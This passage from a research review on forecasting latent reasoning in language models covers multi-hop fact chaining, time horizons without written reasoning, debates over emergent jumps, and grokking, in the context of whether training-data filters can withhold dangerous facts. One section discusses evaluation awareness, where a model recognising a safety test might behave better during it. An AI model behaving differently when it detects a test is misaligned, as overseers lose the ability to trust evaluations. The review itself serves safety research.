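Tests that use only real facts have the opposite problem, because a model can often get the answer without combining facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because her name and that country appear together in many documents, or because the United States is a sensible guess for any question about an Olympic host. In an earlier dataset of questions about celebrities, the subject and answer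 of 85% of the questions appeared together somewhere in one public training corpus.

To build a cleaner test, SOCRATES, the researchers started with about 100,000 questions and removed any whose subject and answer appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. That left 7,232 questions. For each model they tested, they also excluded questions it could answer with the subject's name blanked out, and scored it only on chains whose two facts it knew separately.

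With these precautions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 8.4% of the chains without written reasoning, and GPT-4o completed 7.6%. GPT-4o completed 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Scores without written reasoning were about three times as high on similar questions that lacked these precautions.

The type of bridge entity mattered far more than the choice of model. Both of these models completed over 80% of chains that went through a country but only about 6% of those that went through a year. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 go through a year, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on years. The same models would have scored far higher on a dataset with a larger share of country questions. Drawing a trend through scores from different datasets would therefore be a mistake.

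Yang and colleagues found that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones in the same family. On questions where the comparison was fair, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Model size helped much more when the models could write out their reasoning.

The shortcut-free score is also the one that matters most for filtering. A filter removes documents that mention a dangerous substance and its use together, so a model sees the two facts only in separate documents. OLMo 7B, a small open model, is a direct example. Its full training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the subject and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. At some point in training, the model still correctly answered 13 of the 110 questions for which it had learned both facts.

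### Three hops by January 2026

By January 2026, newer models were doing much better on questions whose intermediate answers are mostly numbers. A two-hop question might ask which element's atomic number equals the number of Colorado's representatives in Congress. A three-hop question might add 1900 to the atomic number of lanthanum and ask on what day of the month that year's Nobel laureate in literature was born. The model had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when allowed to reason in writing, so nearly all of its errors without written reasoning came from failing to chain the facts.

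| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions, which is odd given the other scores. If a model made each join independently with probability $q$, it would answer an $n$-hop question correctly with probability $q^{\,n-1}$. For Gemini 3 Pro, $q = 0.6$ predicts 36% on three hops, close to its actual 34%, but 22% on four. Independent errors therefore don't explain the failure on four hops. The models may have run out of layers in which to look up the next fact, though the longer questions could also have been harder in other ways.

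The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler tokens, meaningless text placed between the question and the answer (here, the numbers from 1 to 300). The model computes on every token, and can apparently use some of that computation to work on the question. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Testing Opus 4 without filler would have shown only about half of its two-hop ability. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that models released before 2024 could not use filler, but that it raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics.

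Gemini 3 Pro's figure is less certain because the model has no setting that turns its reasoning off. The test had to discourage reasoning and discard any response that reported it, which leaves a small chance that some hidden reasoning got through. The gap between the models also depends on which facts the questions use. On a set of more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%.

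Progress was uneven even within one company. Opus 4 did better on these questions than its successor, Opus 4.5, so someone following only Anthropic's releases at that point would have concluded that the ability was declining.

### The forecast that failed

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned the prediction into a public question on the forecasting site Manifold, asking whether a large model would be able by 2026 to give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Euler's age at death.

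Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* required the model to answer without written reasoning and without specific training on this question or on similar combinations of facts. Gao also asked people not to post the answer in the comments, in case it ended up in a training set. To keep the question about scale rather than new inventions, he required the model to be recognisably a transformer, the standard design for language models, and allowed only changes whose benefits more compute or data could have matched.

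The prediction failed. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. The question had been public for almost three years by then, so the models might have memorised the answer, but both also did well on new questions of the same form. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these correctly when each question appeared five times in the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0% correctly with filler.

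Gao's question is easier than a true chain, because a model can look up the two numbers in parallel and then add them. He also proposed a harder version, which asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered the easier question perfectly. On the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro was right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

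### Measuring the ability in minutes

Hop counts apply only to questions about facts. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, used a broader measure, based on how long a task takes a person. It tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning, ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles and programming. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the success rate, which can be written as

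$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the success rate is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

The study found that the horizon had doubled about every 373 days, with a wide interval. The horizons of individual models are uncertain too. GPT-5.5, one of the most recent models, had an estimated horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Extending the trend gave a median forecast of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

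GPT-6 Astra appears to have reached that range within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, estimates the model's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. If the horizon had doubled every 373 days, growing from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years.

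The estimate of about 19 minutes for Astra relies heavily on the assumption that it would fail every task in ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours. The team added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. A curve fitted to the real results alone gives 2.5 hours. If Astra could do some of the imaginary tasks, its horizon would be longer than 19 minutes. Its horizon also varied widely by skill, from about 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to more than two hours on judging another AI agent's actions.

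The raw scores are clearer evidence of a change. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 1% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and Astra solved 55%. On a test of causal reasoning, the score rose from 44% to 100%.

### What happened between Sol and Astra

A set of nested questions shows the change in fact-chaining more directly. To answer the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces one more name with a description. The second describes Belgrade by its position on the Danube, the third describes the Danube using Ulm, a city on the river, and the fourth describes Ulm.

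| Starting point of the question | Steps | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| The Danube | 4 | 0% | 70% |
| Ulm | 5 | 4% | 62% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 0% | 20% |

These are hand-written questions, each asked 20 or 50 times, and they come from a set of only 24, so the exact percentages mean little. But they illustrate how an alarm could work. Sol's scores on the longer chains were close to zero and gave almost no hint of what its successor would do. Its 30% on the shortest was a better sign that longer chains might come within reach. A laboratory worried about a five-step inference would probably learn more from a model's success on two or three steps than from its failures on five. (Scoring only complete answers may also make the change look more abrupt than it was.)

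Astra may also differ from Sol in its architecture. It reportedly uses recurrent depth, a design also called a looped transformer, in which the internal state passes through some of the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes fears that Astra is a step towards AI whose reasoning nobody can read. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours.

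If the reports are correct, the recurrent design could particularly help with chaining. An ordinary model can't look up a fact stored in an early layer once the computation has passed that layer. A loop gives it another chance to do so. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence rather than recurrence, but that doesn't explain how the model fits more lookups into a single answer.

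### Release dates are not model sizes

Suppose a model's horizon $h$ depends on its training compute $C$ and on everything else that developers improve, such as the data, the post-training and the architecture. The growth rate of the horizon then has two parts:

$$\frac{d\log h}{dt} = k\,\frac{d\log C}{dt} + m.$$

A laboratory needs $k$ to forecast a larger model built in the same way, and $m$ is the contribution of everything else. A trend over release dates gives only the total. For example, if compute quadrupled every year while the horizon doubled, compute might account for all of the growth, with $k = \tfrac12$. But the same trend would appear if better methods accounted for all of it, with $k = 0$, and then a larger model trained in the old way would gain nothing. Developers rarely publish the size or training compute of their leading models, so outsiders can't separate the two parts.

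Comparisons that hold the method roughly constant suggest that, at least up to 2024, increasing model size alone improved this ability fairly little. The best evidence is the small gains within model families on SOCRATES. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) adds support, finding that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question. The ability could still rise sharply at larger sizes, and the same study suggests that larger models trained on more data may well do better. Balesni and colleagues concluded that the effect of model size remains unclear.

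The date trend is still useful for predicting what the next product will be able to do, but Astra shows how it can fail. A single unidentified change in method seems to have produced several years of the expected growth at once, and no series of smaller models built with the old method would have revealed it.

### From chaining to induction

Chaining scores measure the danger directly in one situation, when a filter deletes every statement that a certain material leads to a certain weapon but leaves one document linking the material to an intermediate product and another linking that product to the weapon. A model could then recover the deleted statement by chaining. Even here, the published scores probably overstate the risk, because they come from well-known facts that appear in many documents. Test questions such as "which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" also specify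 which facts to look up, and someone who doesn't already know the route to a filtered fact couldn't specify them.

Inducing a fact that no document states is a different task from chaining stored facts. If much of the induction happens during training, extra layers or filler tokens would make little difference when the model answers. Balesni and colleagues warn that two-hop questions are only a convenient proxy for hidden reasoning in general, and that the facts most relevant to safety may be easier for a model to access than trivia.

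In experiments, the two abilities have not developed together. GPT-3.5 could often name the hidden city in *Connecting the Dots*, but the later and stronger GPT-4o scored no better than chance when it had to combine two newly learned facts. A laboratory that relied, as its warning, on tests of chaining new facts would have found no sign of inference in GPT-4o, although a weaker model could already infer a fact that its training data did not state.

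## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the scoring?

Scoring produces many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady progress look like a sudden gain, while a finer score shows the progress in smaller models. Some jumps remain under finer scores, and others depend on chance in training. The jump in chaining from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may also come from the scoring, which counted only complete answers.

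### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Most of the later debate uses their definition.

Arithmetic was the best-known case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported a large jump in arithmetic performance between the version with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion. In Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 starts to manage three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, but four- and five-digit problems only at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer scored at chance level, while models trained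 with 3 to 5 times $10^{23}$ did much better. The two groups differ in compute by a factor of at least thirty, so the results don't show how steeply scores rose between them.

Researchers have also misjudged why a model failed at one scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a Google model of broadly the same kind with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

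Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears could vary. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also considered whether the scoring produced the jumps. On six tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers improved as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only picks a category.

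### How a score can make a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical argument. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, following $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. The probability of the correct token is then

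$$p(N) = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big).$$

Now suppose the correct answer is $L$ tokens long and the score requires all of them. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p(N)^{L}.$$

An alternative score is the edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. It is roughly

$$\text{edit distance} \approx L\,\big(1-p(N)\big).$$

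Both formulas describe the same model, and both change smoothly with $p$. But for a long answer, accuracy stays close to zero until $p$ is high and then rises steeply, while edit distance improves in proportion to $p$. A small test exaggerates the contrast, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but assuming independence still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

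"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument that scoring produces the jumps on four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but when the same outputs were scored by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which would explain why GPT-3 seemed to learn to do three-digit sums before longer ones.

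Steady improvement in edit distance doesn't prove steady improvement in addition, though. If the sum of two four-digit numbers has five digits, the first is always 1. A model that learns only this pattern gets closer to the right answer without having learned to add.

Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate, hand-compiled list of claimed cases, two metrics accounted for over 92%. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model's most probable option is the correct one. When the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump under the second metric and re-scored them using the probabilities it had assigned to the options, the jumps disappeared.

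The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. The count of five metrics depends on a formula that divides the total rise in score by the typical difference between neighbouring models. A forecaster would want warning of a jump to 90% in either of the following cases, but the formula gives very different emergence scores: 8.5 for a model family scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, and 90 for one scoring 0%, 1%, 2% and 90%.

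The most direct demonstration used image models, for which the researchers knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images appeared to emerge suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single characters, but appeared to jump when they were scored on getting several right in a row.

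These experiments show that a score can create a jump, but not that scores create all jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have emergent abilities. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, made a broader forecast than the experiments support, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

### Recalling five facts at once

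Recovering a filtered fact could produce the same kind of curve. Suppose a model can work out the fact only by recalling five remaining facts at once, each independently with probability $p$. It then succeeds with probability $p^5$.

| Chance of recalling each fact | Average number recalled | Chance of recalling all five | Natural logarithm of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | −3.5 |
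| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% | −2.6 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% | −1.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% | −0.5 |

If each row represents a model with ten times the compute of the one above, recall improves by the same amount at each step. The success rate rises by 5 percentage points at the first step and by 26 at the last. Its logarithm changes much more evenly, by between 0.6 and 0.9 per step. A laboratory that gave the first model only 20 of these questions would have a 53% chance of seeing no correct answers. If it also tested the five facts separately in the first three models, it could extend the trend in $p$ and predict the last two rows quite well.

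The success rate for real inference could be higher or lower than in this example. If the five facts come from the same obscure field, a model may tend to know all of them or none, and its success rate will be closer to $p$ than to $p^5$. A model may also know the facts but fail to combine them. Claude Opus 4.5 knew almost all the individual facts in the chaining questions but usually failed to combine them without written reasoning. The ability to combine facts therefore has to be measured separately, and it may follow a different curve.

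### When only the whole answer counts

One objection to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the all-or-nothing outcome is often the one that matters. A program that exploits a software flaw has to run, and a procedure with one wrong step out of five may be useless. In such cases the danger follows $p^5$ and does rise steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people care about. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary score but rises steadily under a finer one.

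A forecaster doesn't have to settle that question of definition. The rise from 3% to 59% in the table is real, but it need not be a surprise. The scoring argument shows that some steep rises are predictable, but that doesn't make them less dangerous.

Predicting them still takes more than a smooth measurement. Wei and colleagues had smooth loss curves in 2022 and could not tell from them at what scale the scores would rise. For arithmetic, the link between the two is fairly simple, because the answer's length is known and each digit can be marked. For a filtered fact, nobody may know how many pieces of evidence the model needs or which ones it will use. (Some newer forecasting methods estimate the link from data.)

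### Thresholds that finer scores do not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offered evidence that some thresholds do not come from the scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, even when their sizes differed greatly.

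On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart and two versions of a set of school math problems), every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and scores then climbed gradually.

The researchers repeated the analysis of the two examinations using the probability the model gave to the correct option. It also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove LaMDA's jumps, did improve earlier. For a question with options $j$, it is

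$$\sum_j (y_j-\hat{y}_j)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always chooses A with certainty averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has used the question. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has learned to spread its bets, and Du and colleagues' models did not beat 0.75 until they passed the threshold.

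The same objection may apply to Schaeffer and colleagues' re-scoring of LaMDA. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest model beat an uninformed guess on the four tasks shown, though they had to assume how the original study scaled the scores. If they are right, the smooth curves showed models becoming less overconfident.

This is good evidence against the claim that a continuous score always reveals early progress, but weaker evidence that nothing was improving inside the models. Suppose the filtered fact is a day of the week, and a model that fails to recall all five supporting facts guesses at random. If $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of recalling all five increases thirteenfold, but the chance of naming the right weekday rises only from 14.5% to 17.0%. Guessing hides the early progress, even under a continuous score. On multiple-choice examinations, a model also can't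 show its knowledge until it has learned to answer with a letter.

Loss is easy to forecast, but a laboratory can find the loss threshold only after some model has crossed it, which limits the threshold's use as a warning. The threshold also depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, as Du and colleagues point out, so 2.2 would not carry over to a model trained on filtered data. With the exponent of 0.054 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, a 5% error in the threshold loss changes the predicted compute by a factor of about 2.5.

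The theoretical case for real thresholds is clearer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. A model with too few layers would still lack the ability under more lenient scoring. The same kind of limit could apply to latent multi-hop reasoning, though less obviously to induction.

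### Models that differ only by luck

Most charts of ability against size show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of their training examples. For one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size.

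At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers well, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average score and the share of successful models rose much more gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could have drawn either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment, depending on the seeds.

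The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing marking had not caused it. They also found a real minimum size. No one-layer model could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was, and highly successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. Most seeds succeeded only at much larger sizes, so the usual chart would have placed the threshold too high.

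Training many large models this way would be far too expensive, so for language the researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised part of the final layers 80 times, and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10% MMLU, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20% MMLU, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The larger model made the same shift with less MMLU data.

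These percentages show that the copies were mainly learning, or failing to learn, to give a valid multiple-choice answer. It's not known whether inferring a hidden fact depends as much on luck. If it does, testing a filter on one small model is risky. Suppose 20% of models of a given size would recover the filtered fact. A laboratory that trains one model of that size has an 80% chance of concluding that the filter works. If it trains ten, it has an 89% chance of seeing at least one recover the fact.

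*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in ordinary language models. The study used Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. One test was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. In the models that learned a task, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. This is a sudden change in a continuous score, though it was measured over training time and on single test questions.

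*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test of the scoring explanation. Researchers would re-score a benchmark with a continuous measure, use the trend before the jump to predict the model size at which the jump should occur, and compare the prediction with the result. A break in the continuous measure would count against the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. Much of that evidence comes from single training runs, so it is less informative about differences between models of different sizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still disagree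 about how unpredictable such jumps are.

### Do models learn to recognise tests gradually?

Two studies of a different ability, evaluation awareness, show how much the results can depend on the measure. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and it matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it. One study reports a steady trend with model size, and the other reports a shift at around 8 billion parameters.

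*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal states of models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, the researchers computed a probe, a direction along which the internal state differed on average between test prompts and ordinary ones. They measured how well the probe separated the two kinds in a fresh set of prompts using the AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt gets a higher probe score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they reported that the distance from 0.5 at each model's best layer followed a power law in model size.

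Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to judge whether a prompt came from a test and to explain why. Another model sorted the explanations. Some were based on surface features, such as a multiple-choice layout or an artificial name, and others on recognising a known benchmark or considering what the prompt was for. They also measured the probes' AUROC on the same six models, so the two measures can be compared directly.

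| Model | Parameters | Explanations based on memory or purpose | Best probe's distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 1.5% | 0.12 |
| Phi-3 Mini | about 4 billion | 4.5% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 16% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 32.5% | 0.29 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 14 billion | 37% | 0.28 |

The probe score rises fairly gradually across the same models whose explanations change a great deal. Most of this apparent disagreement arises because the two results measure different things. The probe measures whether tests and ordinary prompts look different inside the model, while the other measure concerns the reasons the model gives. A model could become slightly better at spotting tests while giving very different reasons, so both results can be true. In the arithmetic case, by contrast, the two scores came from grading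 the same outputs more or less strictly.

Neither result is enough to establish the shape of a curve. The shift near 8 billion parameters depends on a single model of that size, the only one from its family in the comparison. Its 16% result lies between those of smaller and larger models, and a smooth curve that steepens would fit as well as a threshold. The explanations may also differ from what led the model to its answer.

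The power law also has problems. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not improve with size, saying that their results were anomalous and that earlier work had found contamination with test data. Choosing the best layer tends to favour large models, which usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck. Scoring probes by how far their AUROC is from 0.5 also counts a probe that gets the answer backwards as a success. Phi-3 Medium's best probe has an AUROC of 0.22, so it usually gives *ordinary* prompts the higher score. A smooth trend in this measure would be a weak basis for predicting how a larger model will behave when tested.

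### What to record for a filtered fact

The competing explanations predict different results when a laboratory trains small models on filtered data and asks for the missing fact.

| Explanation | What smaller models would do | Best early sign |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Recover the fact rarely, with a steadily rising probability | The log-probability of the fact |
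| A threshold in loss (Du and colleagues) | Stay at chance, even under continuous scores | How close the loss is to the threshold, if anyone knows it |
| Luck in training (Zhao and colleagues) | Split into some that recover the fact and others that do not | The share of training runs that succeed |
| A minimum number of layers | Fail, whatever the score | Success on shorter chains |

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same fact. A model might need enough layers to combine the evidence, acquire the ability in only some training runs, and then improve steadily at recalling each piece. A forecaster therefore needs several measurements, most of which take little extra work once the models are trained.

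The log-probability of the filtered fact is the most useful score, but only when compared with those of plausible wrong answers. Du and colleagues point out that correct and incorrect options can become more probable together. In the earlier city experiment, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara. A rise in Ankara's probability would have been a false alarm if Istanbul's had risen just as fast. The difference between the two log-probabilities is therefore a better score. The forecaster should record it separately for every fact and for several wordings of the question, because an average can hide one fact that a model has already recovered.

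The laboratory should also test the supporting facts one at a time and in shorter combinations. If the model reliably recalls the facts but still gets the combined answer wrong, it has trouble combining them, and better recall will not predict when that changes. The laboratory should still record the all-or-nothing success rate, because the danger level $p^{*}$ is defined in terms of it. Measuring a low rate takes many questions or repeated attempts.

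A laboratory can train several small models with different seeds and report every result, but it can't do this at the largest size. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that leading laboratories have only one run of each frontier model, and that most of the abilities they worry about have no known precursor. Even if half of the small models recover a fact, the laboratory won't know whether its one large model will do so until it tests the model.

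## What does grokking show about when a model begins to infer?

Grokking shows that a model can gradually develop the mechanism for an inference while its test scores stay near zero. The scores then rise fairly quickly, so the model seems to learn the inference suddenly. Researchers have produced this pattern in small models that learn to combine facts. The long delay probably matters less in ordinary pretraining. Internal signs precede the rise in scores, but they are useful mainly when researchers already know what to look for.

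### Learning the answers before the rule

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of mathematical operations. One table covered division modulo 97. (In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.) Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out the structure from the table itself. The researchers trained it on half of the cells and tested it on the rest.

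The network fitted its training cells almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. It improved very little on the held-out test cells until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million steps, or roughly 100,000 passes through the same data, to get almost all of them right. The loss on the test cells rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so anyone extending the trend would have wrongly concluded that the network was moving away from the rule.

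The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In another table, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the cells, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test scores rose more or less together.

Grokking also depended on the training set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tables, by controlling the size of the starting weights. Longer training does not always produce grokking. In a single trial for *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network trained for 1.5 million steps on arithmetic still scored zero on held-out test problems.

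### What changes before the score does

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ by adding their angles. It then scores every candidate answer $c$ using waves of the form

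$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right).$$

The network adds waves of five frequencies $k$, which all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

The researchers used the five frequencies to build two progress measures, which are numbers that track an ability before it shows in the test score. For the first, they kept only these frequencies in the network's output and measured the loss, to see how well the rule worked alone. For the second, they removed only these frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss rises as the network comes to rely on the rule instead of memorised answers.

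The network memorised the training data during its first 1,400 passes through it. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, both measures showed the rule forming, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common training technique that slightly shrinks all the weights at every step, so that unneeded weights approach zero.

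The measures explain the jump but could not have predicted it, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network before applying the measures to earlier saved copies. They acknowledge that they could not tell beforehand when the jump would come.

They also found that with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply partway through training. A model can therefore learn a rule abruptly without a grokking delay. This matters for pretraining, where data is plentiful.

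### Why a rule can displace memorised answers

In 2023 Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between two circuits, meaning parts of the network that carry out particular computations. One circuit memorises and the other applies a general rule. As Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, the memorising circuit forms sooner but needs larger weights for every example added, while the rule costs the same however many examples it covers. Suppose, as a simplification, that memorising costs $m$ per example and the rule costs a fixed amount $g$. The two then break even at a critical dataset size of

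$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{g}{m}.$$

Above this dataset size, weight decay gradually shifts the network from memorising to the rule. Near it, neither circuit has much of an advantage, so the network should generalise late and only partly, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. Below it, training should favour memorising even if the network has already learned the rule, which they called ungrokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they predicted both effects and then confirmed them. This supports the theory better than a good fit to the original curve would, since many explanations could account for one delayed jump.

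### Grokking the combination of facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to latent multi-hop reasoning. They trained transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. These 40,000 atomic facts had the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". An inferred fact combines two atomic facts, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964".

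The researchers set aside 5% of the atomic facts. The model trained on all the atomic facts, including these, but the inferred facts in its training data came only from the other 95%. The researchers then gave it two tests. One used new combinations of facts that the model had seen in other combinations. The other used the set-aside facts, which it had seen only on their own.

In the main run, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2% of the new combinations correctly. Its accuracy on these combinations kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. On combinations of set-aside facts, the model showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps.

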